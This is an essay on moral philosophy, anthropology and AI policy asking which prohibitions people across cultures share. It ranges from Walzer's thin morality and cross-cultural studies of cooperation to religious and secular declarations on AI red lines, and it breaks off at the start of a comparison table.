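The American political theorist Michael Walzer thinks people discover what they share by watching each other protest. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he recalls television pictures from 1989 of people marching through Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew little about their culture, but he understood at once that they wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, and that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of the Communist Party elite. The marchers would have disagreed with each other, and with him, about taxes or health care.

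Walzer calls the morality that strangers can recognise "thin", and the detailed morality of a particular culture "thick". He thinks morality is thick from the start, whereas philosophers often suppose that all cultures began with a few common principles and elaborated them differently. In his view, the thin part becomes visible only on special occasions, such as a confrontation with tyranny. Someone who collected many such occasions would probably arrive at rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny.

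Walzer warns that nobody could state these rules in neutral language. Americans and Europeans would probably express them as rights, which is their own thick vocabulary. He therefore disagrees with Rawls, who wanted principles that depend on no particular worldview. He also rejects the idea that people could agree only on a fair procedure for debate and let the debate settle the rules. He argues that a procedure designed to make all speakers free and equal already contains much more than a minimum.

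Recognition is a rather weak basis for a law. Walzer admits that people who sympathize with the protesters also add their own meanings to "truth" and "justice". Their sympathy can show that they hate something they call tyranny, but an enforcer can't use it to determine which governments are tyrannies.

The philosopher Sissela Bok relies more on comparing societies. In *Common Values* (1995), she argues that every human group has had to work out some duties of mutual support and loyalty, some limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and at least rudimentary standards of fair procedure for settling disputes. Her claim is about what societies do, so anthropologists' field data can count for or against it. But a group can observe all of these values among its own members and still raid its neighbours, so even if every society forbids murder, some may not forbid murdering foreigners.

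Another approach is to ask religious leaders to sign a common text, as the Parliament of the World's Religions, an interfaith gathering, did in Chicago in 1993. The Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Küng wrote the first draft, and according to the Parliament of the World's Religions (2018), he and the Parliament's leaders spent months revising it with scholars and leaders from various traditions. *Kosmos Journal* counts 143 signatories, including Buddhists, Jains, Muslims, Sikhs and Neo-Pagans. The Council for a Parliament of the World's Religions later gave the number as nearly two hundred.

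The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Towards a Global Ethic* (1993) bases its rules on the Golden Rule and the demand to treat every human being humanely. It forbids killing, stealing, lying and sexual immorality, and pairs each prohibition with a positive command, such as "Have respect for life!" In 2018 the Parliament's trustees approved a fifth prohibition, on greed.

It is unclear whom the declaration represents. In *Toward a Global Ethic*, McCann defends its relevance to Asia but notes that a Swiss theologian wrote it for a meeting in the United States, though many Asians took part. The signatories also could not commit their religions to it.

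A bigger problem is that the text becomes much more controversial once the signatories explain its rules. Almost everyone opposes theft, but a libertarian would reject the signatories' further claim that nobody has the right to use their possessions without concern for the needs of society and the Earth. They call for disarmament under the rule against killing. They condemn sexual immorality but do not say whether it includes contraception or homosexuality. They concede that a universal consensus on many disputed questions, including bioethics and sexual ethics, will be hard to reach.

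### Why prohibitions are easier to share

Hart observes that law and morality mostly require people to refrain from certain acts, and much less often to provide active services. Gert explains this by arguing that a ban on causing harm takes away little freedom, since people can do anything else they like. A duty to relieve all the harm in the world would never end and would leave people no time for their own projects. His system therefore requires people not to cause harm but only encourages them to relieve it.

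Duties to help also have to be assigned to someone. Everyone can refrain from killing a given child, but someone in particular has to feed the child. Bok is probably right that every society has duties of support, but cultures disagree about who owes support to whom, including how far the duty to feed a child falls on parents, relatives, neighbours or the state.

People can also agree that something is wrong without agreeing on what would be right. Walzer's example is the prophet Isaiah, who condemned "grinding the face of the poor". Readers today see at once that this is unjust, though they disagree about what the poor are owed and might be puzzled by Isaiah's idea of a just society.

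A rule can be controversial even when it only forbids something, as bans on blasphemy show. The prohibitions most widely accepted across value systems are those against harms that nearly everyone fears for themselves.

Enforcing a prohibition also requires positive action. The philosopher Henry Shue pointed out in *Basic Rights* (1980) that protecting people from assault takes police, courts and taxes. States that agree on a worldwide ban on engineered plagues would still have to agree on who pays for inspections and who must admit the inspectors.

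### Negative human rights as limits on AI

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) applies the preference for prohibitions to AI. A negative right protects a person from interference, such as torture, while a positive right entitles them to something, such as schooling. The paper proposes an international convention that would require civilian AI systems to respect a limited set of negative rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky are confident that the set would include the rights to life, security and property and the right not to be tortured. An AI system that respected the rights in the set could pursue any goals its owner gave it.

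Under this proposal, an act complies with human rights if a designated system of courts would judge that it does. Developers would train AI systems on past cases and other legal sources to predict such judgments, and the systems would discard any plan the courts would probably condemn. A court usually has to decide which rights are at stake, whether the conduct interferes with them and whether the law allows the interference. Most rights permit some exceptions, such as limits on free speech to protect national security, but nothing can justify torture.

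As evidence that people could agree on such a convention, Bajgar and Horenovsky note that practically all countries protect life, bodily integrity and property to some extent. They also cite the rights in China's constitution and in the African and American human rights treaties, and a review by Jobin and colleagues (2019) that found a principle of avoiding harm in 60 of 84 lists of AI principles.

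Some critics suspect that human rights are a Western export. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, accept that Western governments have sometimes used human rights strategically. They reply that anti-colonial movements and Arab Spring protesters also claimed these rights, and that people from the global South helped build the institutions that enforce them.

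Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that states do not fully agree on the negative rights citizens hold against their governments. They expect agreement about AI to be easier, because even authoritarian rulers do not want dangerous machines violating rights in their streets. This argument is plausible, but it supports only rules for machines. A ruler could agree that no civilian AI system may kill his citizens and still reject a world authority that would stop his police from killing them. A prohibition list would also bind governments, but Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military and security uses of AI.

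Relying on courts also postpones part of the disagreement. Bajgar and Horenovsky quote the political theorist Richard Bellamy's observation that drafters of charters use abstract language to promote agreement. States with very different views could sign a vague convention, leaving judges to decide later what it means. Those states would therefore have good reason to fight over who appoints the judges.

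### Disagreement about whom a rule protects

People who accept the rule "do not kill" may disagree about whom it protects and what counts as killing. In the case of human embryos, Gert writes that some people think morality fully protects any being that would become a moral agent if nobody interfered. Others think such a being must already be able to feel to get full protection, and others think the pregnant woman always has greater protection. Gert thinks informed, impartial and rational people can hold any of these views.

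Human rights treaties contain the same disagreement. The American Convention on Human Rights, which Bajgar and Horenovsky cite, protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". The European Convention does not define when life begins, and the European Court of Human Rights has declined to settle the question for its member states.

The people who signed the 1993 declaration disagree about killing animals. Jains regard non-violence towards all living things as a central duty, while many Muslims sacrifice an animal at the festival of Eid al-Adha. Both could sign because the text describes animals and plants as deserving "protection, preservation, and care" but reserves unconditional protection for human beings. The shared wording would therefore give very little support to a Jain who wanted "do not kill" to cover cattle.

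People could disagree about whether a digital mind can be a victim and about what counts as harming it. Someone who thinks a computer program cannot feel anything would regard deleting it as damage to property at most. Even someone who thinks it is a person would have to decide whether it is killing to delete one of two identical copies, or to pause the program and never restart it. Gert mentions a somewhat similar disagreement about humans, over whether doctors break the rule against killing when they switch off a ventilator at the patient's request.

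Defenders of a minimal morality can reply that a list should begin with the cases on which people agree. Gert argues that people can agree on the overwhelming majority of moral questions even if a few disputes can't be resolved. Bajgar and Horenovsky would protect humans now and add animals or digital minds if a consensus developed. Prabhakaran and colleagues likewise say that respect for human rights is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

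The reply works well for the murder of adults, since nobody has to settle the status of embryos before banning it. It is less satisfying to people who believe that embryos are persons, because a list that omits embryos allows what they regard as mass killing. Digital minds raise a further problem. If they were easy to copy, they could come to outnumber humans, and it would then be unclear whether the rule protected most of the minds in existence.

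### Majorities who would deny protection

A minimal morality taken from public opinion could also exclude people whose humanity nobody disputes. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper on AI training, collect evidence of this:

- Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries, and about a dozen of them allow the death penalty for it in law or in practice.
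- Majorities in several Muslim-majority countries support religious penalties that include death for leaving Islam.
- About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries most adults believe it.

Some of their other evidence is weaker because it records what people observe rather than what they approve of. In one survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but many of them may resent it.

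Kazeev and Phan conclude that developers should openly state a non-negotiable floor and defend it on its merits, and stop presenting limits on AI as temporary departures from what people prefer. They propose that an AI system should aim to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They justify this floor by saying that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, honest communication and predictable rules. Above the floor, AI systems could adapt to different cultures.

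Their general argument is stronger than their choice of lawfulness as the minimum. They take lawfulness to mean respect for predictable rules that officials apply uniformly, and a law that punishes apostasy with death could meet that standard. They recognise unjust laws as a separate problem, but mainly discuss laws that force an AI system to mislead people. Rawls's short list of human rights, which includes some liberty of conscience, would give apostates more protection.

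A minimal morality defended on its merits can also exclude views that many thoughtful people hold. In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) wants AI systems to apply a universal moral threshold drawn from ethical theory and to allow local values only within that threshold. It would exclude the claim that undocumented immigrants have no right to basic protection, but also the refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million. Yet a respectable ethical tradition holds that one may never kill an innocent person.

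Someone who still wants to base the list on agreement can reply that an overlapping consensus does not simply record current opinion, and that believers sometimes change their minds, as the Catholic Church did about religious freedom. This is fair, but it does not help an apostate who needs protection before the majority reconsiders.

Defending a rule on its merits would protect the apostate sooner, but the majority might not accept the rule as legitimate. Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair procedure can still produce bad norms. They recommend publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities can challenge it. That may be enough for a commercial chatbot, because users who dislike its rules can often switch to another. People could not switch to another global enforcer, so those who lost the argument would have to live under a rule they rejected.

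## What anthropologists have found about moral rules shared across societies

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned that one society may regard as antisocial what another considers a human right. The board granted, however, that every society has ideas of right and wrong. The Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry takes nearly the opposite view, saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code" (World Economic Forum, 2019). If Curry is right, drafters of a prohibition list could base many of its bans on moral rules people already hold, and would less often have to impose a ban on a majority that rejects it.

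### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) surveyed ethnographies, which are descriptions of societies by researchers who have lived in them, to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to identify situations in which everyone can gain by cooperating. For example, two people who want the same tool could fight over it, but both avoid injury if they leave it with whoever had it first.

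They derived seven behaviours from such situations: helping relatives, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They predicted that people in every culture would consider all seven morally good.

Curry and his colleagues drew their material from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of thousands of ethnographies. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. To qualify, a society needed at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and an ethnographer who had stayed for more than a year and knew the language. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704.

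Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 overall, but it ranged from 0.75 for property to 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, where the third coder had counted sharing of any kind and Curry and Mullins had counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph, so the final figures are not independent judgements.

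In 961 of the coders' 962 observations, the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to their ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and unafraid. Curry and colleagues explain this as one cooperative value (the display of strength) outweighing another (property), and they note that seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property. The explanation is plausible, but a theory that treats its exceptions as clashes between cooperative values is difficult to refute.

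The coding instructions also made a near-perfect score easier to reach, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as moral approval. An ethnographer might use either phrase without meaning that people approved. Still, the coders would probably have noticed if a society had condemned helping relatives or respecting other people's property, and they found no such society.

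### A machine reading of 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled a dictionary of words and phrases for each behaviour, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fair division. To do this, they asked colleagues for suggestions, added related terms from a large lexical database and deleted those that did not fit. A program then counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labelled as about ethics.

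The table gives the percentage of societies in which people or the program found each behaviour. The program's figures for bravery also include generosity.

| Behaviour | Original 60, coded by people | Original 60, coded by program | All 256, coded by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Repaying favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
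| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The program overcounts badly. It found family values in 579 of the paragraphs used for comparison, while human coders had found them in 138. Its agreement with the human coders, measured by kappa, was between 0.08 and 0.25. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors in the other 196 societies, because moral words are about as common there, and that the true percentages are therefore also similar. This is reasonable, but they did not check it by having people code paragraphs from those societies.

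The program also cannot distinguish approval from disapproval. It would give the same score to a paragraph calling it wrong to help one's family as to one calling it right. The 2024 study therefore adds evidence that these topics come up in ethics worldwide, but very little evidence that people everywhere judge them the same way.

Alfano and colleagues learned more about disagreement by reading some of the paragraphs themselves. One ethnographer wrote that the Bedouin regard stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of. Others reported that Greek shepherds admire an animal thief who doesn't get caught, and that Pashtun families encourage children to steal from other houses. On the island of Wogeo, relatives found it funny when young men stole garden produce from another village. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Two ethnographers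 contradict each other about the Navajo, one reporting that every debt must be repaid and the other that there is no moral obligation to return a favour.

### Why approval of cooperation is not a ban

In both studies, coders recorded a positive result when people praised a behaviour or condemned its opposite. The totals therefore mix ideals with prohibitions instead of counting prohibitions alone. For example, a society may admire brave people without punishing cowards.

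Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. The coders found approval of fair division in only nine of the 60 societies, but this does not mean that the other 51 reject it. They found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, which suggests that many values are missing because the records are incomplete. Still, a society cannot be counted as sharing a value when there is no evidence that it does. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, lists further problems with databases of this kind, including unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

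A global enforcer might have to stop some of the behaviours that counted as cooperation. The codebook's examples include going to war to defend one's group and avenging the death of a relative. Curry and colleagues cite older data in which custom prescribed revenge in 48 of the 80 societies with information on the question. They also cite a comparison in which vengeance by a victim's kin was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38 of them. Among the Pashtun, an unavenged murder dishonours the dead man's family. A Pashtun family could share the value of reciprocity with the rest of humanity and still reject a rule that left all punishment to the authorities.

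People can also share values but rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others put the group first, but their method could not measure such priorities. The archive also could not show disagreement within a society, such as between men and women or between a majority and a minority. An ethnographer's summary of "the Pashtun view" does not show how many Pashtuns hold it, so it is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus.

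The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the 2019 study, found it odd that the seven values did not include a rule against hitting people. He suspected that any community would hold someone to account for punching a stranger in the face. Curry and colleagues replied that harm is not a basic moral category. They predict, based on their theory, that people will condemn an assault, approve of punishment and self-defence, and regard some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If they are right, a general ban on harming people goes well beyond the moral rules that societies share.

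Bloom also pointed out that people everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which seem to have little to do with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and purity. Curry and colleagues, however, think cooperation may explain much of sexual morality. Whoever is right, societies can all treat a subject as a moral matter but have different rules about it, and a worldwide ban in such an area would be contested.

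### Killing, theft and incest

Writers who want evidence of shared prohibitions often cite *Human Universals* (1991), in which the anthropologist Donald Brown describes features he thinks exist in every society. Curry and colleagues point out that the book provides no data for its claims about morality, and they treat those claims as hypotheses.

A supplement to Curry and colleagues' study collects earlier comparisons, some of which deal with forbidden acts. The Finnish scholar Edvard Westermarck concluded in 1906, from very wide reading rather than a representative sample, that all peoples prohibit homicide and theft. He also observed that the ban on killing usually protected members of the community, while custom often permitted or even praised killing strangers. The supplement contains no count of how many societies forbid killing a fellow member, although this is probably the most important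 rule for a prohibition list. Hart's argument from survival makes it very likely that almost every society has this ban.

The exceptions to the rule against killing vary much more. The figures on vengeance show that many societies allowed a victim's relatives to kill, and many others did not. Societies have also differed over executing criminals and killing newborns whose parents could not raise them.

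People also disagree about killing one person to save several. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas of this kind. They found the same order of preference in every country, with people more willing to divert a runaway trolley towards one victim than to push someone into its path, but the strength of these preferences varied substantially. People were more reluctant to sacrifice anyone in countries where it is hard to leave one's friends and find new ones. Support for a ban on killing that allowed exceptions for emergencies would therefore vary between countries.

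The evidence on theft is better. A comparison of ten foraging societies found that all ten condemned stealing, while only five were on record as condemning cheating. The sample is small, and four of the ten were Inuit. The Orokaiva of New Guinea have a word, *igege*, that an ethnographer translated as "moral prohibition". His examples included stealing a man's vegetables, canoes or spears, usurping his fishing rights and taking his dog out to hunt.

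But societies that forbid theft may disagree about whom it is wrong to steal from and what people can own. The codebook in the 2019 study lists refraining from theft "from your group at least", so a society that raids outsiders' cattle could meet this criterion if its members don't steal from each other. Curry and colleagues also noticed that what people could own varied considerably, and included land, movable goods and other people.

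A 1991 study of 129 societies found an explicit prohibition of incest in only 33, although many people assume that every society has one. Most of the others probably didn't approve of incest. Where hardly anyone wants to have sex with a sibling, people may never need to state the rule, and an ethnographer may never write it down. Many of the rules the study found concerned more distant relatives and varied with inheritance and social rank. Even the taboo on incest between close relatives has exceptions, since ordinary families in Roman Egypt sometimes arranged marriages between brothers and sisters.

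Surveys suggest that modern countries differ less in their views on dishonesty than in their views on sex. In a reanalysis of answers from about 90 countries, a respondent's country accounted for 9% of the variation in views on matters such as lying, but 22% on matters such as homosexuality. An older study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia found general agreement on which acts society should not tolerate and how severely it should punish them.

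A more direct way to study prohibitions is to start with lists of forbidden acts. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists (2025)* describes an attempt to do this by having AI models group behaviours believed to bring divine punishment into general categories. The lists came from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel and from more recent ethnographies. This method makes it less likely that a theory will determine in advance what counts as moral, but it does not establish how many societies share each taboo.

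### Judging acts that happen far away

A world authority would ask people to care about crimes in places they will never see. Many psychologists, following Elliot Turiel, hold that adults regard rules about harm, rights and justice as valid everywhere, whatever the authorities say. Evolutionary theorists expect distant crimes to arouse weaker feelings, because someone who condemns a wrongdoer takes a risk and benefits mainly through a better reputation among neighbours.

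*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) tested these predictions on 237 adults. The participants lived in five small-scale societies in Bolivia, Ecuador, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, in a Ukrainian village, and in cities in California. They heard seven short stories in which a man did things such as steal a stranger's money, beat his wife without provocation, bribe a witness or rape a woman he did not know. They rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good, then rated it again as if a local authority had called it "not bad", as if it had happened long ago, or as if it had happened far away in another society.

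On average, participants in all seven societies judged the acts less severely when they were long past or far away. An authority's approval also made judgements less severe, an effect that was statistically significant in four societies and weaker in the other three. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgements most and the Fijian islanders least, with the Californians in the middle. People still generally considered the acts bad.

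The psychologists Piazza and Sousa argued in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial* (2016) that the data actually support the universalist view, because only a minority of participants had stopped calling an act wrong and only a minority had softened their judgement at all. Piazza and Sousa also objected to the graded scale and thought that participants should simply have said whether the act was wrong.

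Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not indifference. They reanalysed the answers as a choice between bad and not bad, and the effect remained in six of the seven societies. They also found that when an authority approved of the act, the share of people whose ratings became more lenient was, averaged across societies, more than four times the share whose ratings became harsher. The ratio was more than nine when the act was long past and more than eleven when it was far away.

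Both sides are partly right. Fessler and colleagues have good evidence that distance weakens condemnation, but most people did not change their answers. *Folk Moral Objectivism* also supports the universalist side, because most participants in its experiments treated unjust harm as wrong everywhere, and far fewer did so when the harm did not seem unjust.

A later experiment shows the size of the effect more clearly. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used a nine-point scale, where 1 meant extremely bad and 5 meant neither good nor bad. When the act took place in a distant society, the average rating in Los Angeles rose from 1.98 to 2.23, and the average in Seoul rose from 2.01 to 2.61. These changes are fairly small, and people still firmly condemned the act, which is encouraging for a ban that has to protect people abroad.

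However, the people interviewed gave up nothing by rating an act. Fessler and colleagues expect that distance would matter more if people had to spend their own resources to punish a wrongdoer. They did not test this, but citizens would face that kind of choice when deciding whether to fund a global enforcer or admit its inspectors. The effect of authority is another reason for caution about public support for a list of prohibitions. If a national leader declared a forbidden act acceptable, some people might come to mind it less.

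### Whether intentions matter

People who forbid the same act may still disagree about who is guilty of it. In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked people in ten societies to judge stories about battery, theft, the poisoning of a well and breaches of food taboos. Two of the societies were Western, one in Los Angeles and one in rural Ukraine, and the other eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The Western participants gave a lot of weight to whether the person had acted on purpose. In some of the other societies, intentions mattered much less, and sometimes not at all. The islanders of Yasawa in Fiji judged a series of wrongs about equally harshly whether or not they were deliberate (Cognition and Culture, *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*).

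Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong concern with intentions in industrial societies may be a fairly recent cultural development. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* reviews another experiment, in Fiji, that supports a cultural explanation. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, where custom discourages speculation about other people's thoughts, judged accidental harm more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But when the experimenters directed participants' attention to a character's thoughts, the islanders' judgements changed more than the other groups' did. Evidently the islanders could consider intentions but did not normally do so when assigning blame.

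Poisoning a well resembles releasing an engineered plague, since either act can kill people the culprit never meets. If a virus escaped from a laboratory by accident, people who judge mainly by results might want to treat the researchers like terrorists, while others would consider that a serious injustice. Drafters could avoid part of the dispute by banning the dangerous work itself, so inspectors would not need to establish motives. They would still have to agree on how to punish people who broke the ban by mistake.

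### Members, strangers and new kinds of mind

The values that Curry and colleagues found mostly protect people within a relationship, such as relatives, members of the group or partners in an exchange. Two hostile tribes can both value group loyalty and still have no reason to stop fighting. A worldwide ban on invasion has to restrain people who sincerely believe that attacking outsiders serves their community.

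However, shared moral rules also cover some wrongs against strangers. In three of the stories that Fessler and colleagues used, the victim was a stranger to the wrongdoer, and participants condemned almost all of the acts. But none of the stories described someone harming foreigners to benefit the participant's own group. Fessler and colleagues also exclude conflict between groups from their prediction that people care less about distant events, so their results provide little evidence about how people would judge their own side in a war.

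Protection can spread to more people over time. Westermarck explained some of the moral differences between societies by how far their members had extended their concern for others. Curry and colleagues suspect that approval of fair division was rare in their sample partly because people seldom had to cooperate with anonymous strangers of equal status. If so, growing dependence on foreigners for trade and safety should strengthen the rules that protect them. This is a conjecture, but the history of commerce and international law makes it plausible.

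A digital mind would be in a weaker position. No society in the archive had to decide how to treat one, so the ethnographic evidence is indirect. On the cooperative theory, people would have reason to include digital minds in their morality if those minds became useful and independent partners, but less reason if an owner could copy or switch them off at will. People might then classify a digital mind as property, as many societies once classified slaves. Respect for property, the most widespread value in the 60 societies, would then favour the computer's owner over the mind running on it.

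## What religious and secular declarations on AI agree to forbid

Anthropologists can only report how people judge acts that their societies already know, so the ethnographic record doesn't cover superintelligence or machines that choose whom to kill. The nearest direct evidence is a series of joint declarations on AI that religious leaders, scientists and campaigners have signed since 2020. Nearly all the signatories want humans to stay in control of AI, but they agree much less on which acts to forbid.

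### Religious declarations

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the Italian government. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), and a group of Eastern religions followed in Hiroshima in July 2024. Catholic, Muslim, Israeli Jewish and Japanese interfaith organisations convened the Hiroshima meeting, according to Religions for Peace's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026).

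The Rome Call has unusually wide religious support, but it mostly describes good practice. The nearest thing to a ban is a general statement that nobody should use AI to exploit people. An arms manufacturer could accept the whole document and keep developing weapons that select their own targets. A more specific ban was available. A few weeks before the Hiroshima signing, Pope Francis had urged the G7 to ban lethal autonomous weapons, saying that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

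Christian and Jewish leaders made a more specific joint statement in Rome on 23 October 2025. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes much of the statement, which calls for AI that is accurate and transparent, protects privacy and security, and serves human dignity and the common good. It also sets one "moral red line", that nobody should develop superintelligence until people agree that it is safe and controllable and the wider public wants it. The signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals in the United States, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of the Jewish organisation 18Forty.

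The signatories of the joint statement base human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image, but they also appeal to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an atheist could accept their red line without the theology. One signatory, Kristine Torjesen of the Christian science organisation BioLogos, wrote separately that the international community must ban AI from waging war autonomously. The quoted parts of the joint statement do not include that demand.

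In 2026 participants at a summit in Athens reaffirmed the statement, around the time Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on AI. They also started Moral Compass, an initiative to train religious leaders and develop ways to assess whether AI systems fit ethical and religious values. The National Association of Evangelicals lists the statement's principles in its account of the summit but does not mention the red line on superintelligence. The participants may still support the red line, though the association evidently preferred to publicise the principles.

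### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant includes more religions but has no agreed text yet. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organises it with Joanna Shields, a former technology executive and British politician. The first roundtable took place in New York on 30 April 2026. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as participants, along with Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Sikh, Buddhist and Baha'i organisations. They met under Chatham House rules, which allow people to report what they heard but not who said it.

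Reports differ on where the later meetings were planned. IBTimes UK lists Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore, followed by a final summit in Abu Dhabi. *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI, developing covenant* lists Shanghai instead of Beijing and adds Rome. The organisers then announced meetings in Paris for 26 June (Paris Guardian), in Nairobi for 13 October and in Singapore for 4 December. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) describes the Singapore meeting as the fourth, after New York, Paris and Kenya, so the roundtables planned for China and India had apparently not taken place by then. It also says the initiative is still helping to draft an ethical framework and gives no date for the Abu Dhabi summit, so the summit had probably not adopted a covenant by early December.

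Any joint text that is adopted will consist of voluntary commitments without legal force. Shields does not seem to want a ban on AI development, writing in *Putting Humanity First in the AI Era* that shutting AI down is "neither possible nor plausible" and that faith leaders should engage with the people building it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that such conversations assume companies will build these systems, when people should be asking whether they want them at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, which reports this criticism, also quotes a participant, Rabbi Diana Gerson, as saying, "Religious communities see priorities differently." A voluntary text could avoid both disagreements by leaving out every ban that any participant dislikes, which would again favour the permissive side.

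### Secular declarations

Secular campaigners have asked more directly for prohibitions. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. They include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the main prize in computer science), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. It is encouraging that the call has signatories from both the United States and China, because they lead AI development.

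However, the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. It gives only examples, such as AI control of nuclear launches, weapons that kill without "meaningful human control", and superhuman persuasion used to manipulate large populations. An encyclopaedia article on the call adds bioweapon design and AI systems that copy themselves without human permission. Signatories could therefore agree that governments need red lines but disagree about every example.

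About seven weeks before the deadline, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration from talks on AI safety. It identifies three areas of consensus: predictable regulation, quick results on matters such as incident reporting and verification, and rigorous evaluation of AI models. None of these is a prohibition, though they could help enforce one later.

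In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its only demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. A list compiled by the G20 Interfaith Forum shows that the religious signatories included a former general secretary of the SGPC, the body that manages many Sikh temples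 in India.

This ban is a moratorium because it would end once stated conditions are met, but those conditions are undefined. Nobody has specified which scientists must agree, or whether "public buy-in" means a majority of the world or a majority in each country. The definition of superintelligence also varies. FLI describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Christian and Jewish statement refers to "most" of them, so a system could meet the second definition years before the first.

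Two longer texts make many more specific demands. In *Fraternity in the age of AI*, experts from various countries and faiths appealed to Pope Leo XIV and other leaders in September 2025 for a binding treaty and an independent institution with powers to enforce it. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a meeting in New Orleans. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) reports that the declaration's supporters include faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations. They endorse only the "spirit" of its principles, so a signature does not commit anyone to a particular clause.

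### Where the wording is specific

In the table, "ban" means the text rules out a fairly definite act, and "principle" means it states only a general aim. "Example" means the organisers suggested a ban without asking signatories to endorse it. The entries for the Christian and Jewish statement rely on the passages Christian Daily quotes. The table omits the Faith-AI Covenant because it has no text to compare.

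| Declaration | AI-built weapons of mass destruction | Machines deciding to kill | Loss of human control | Super-intelligence | Manipulation | AI personhood |
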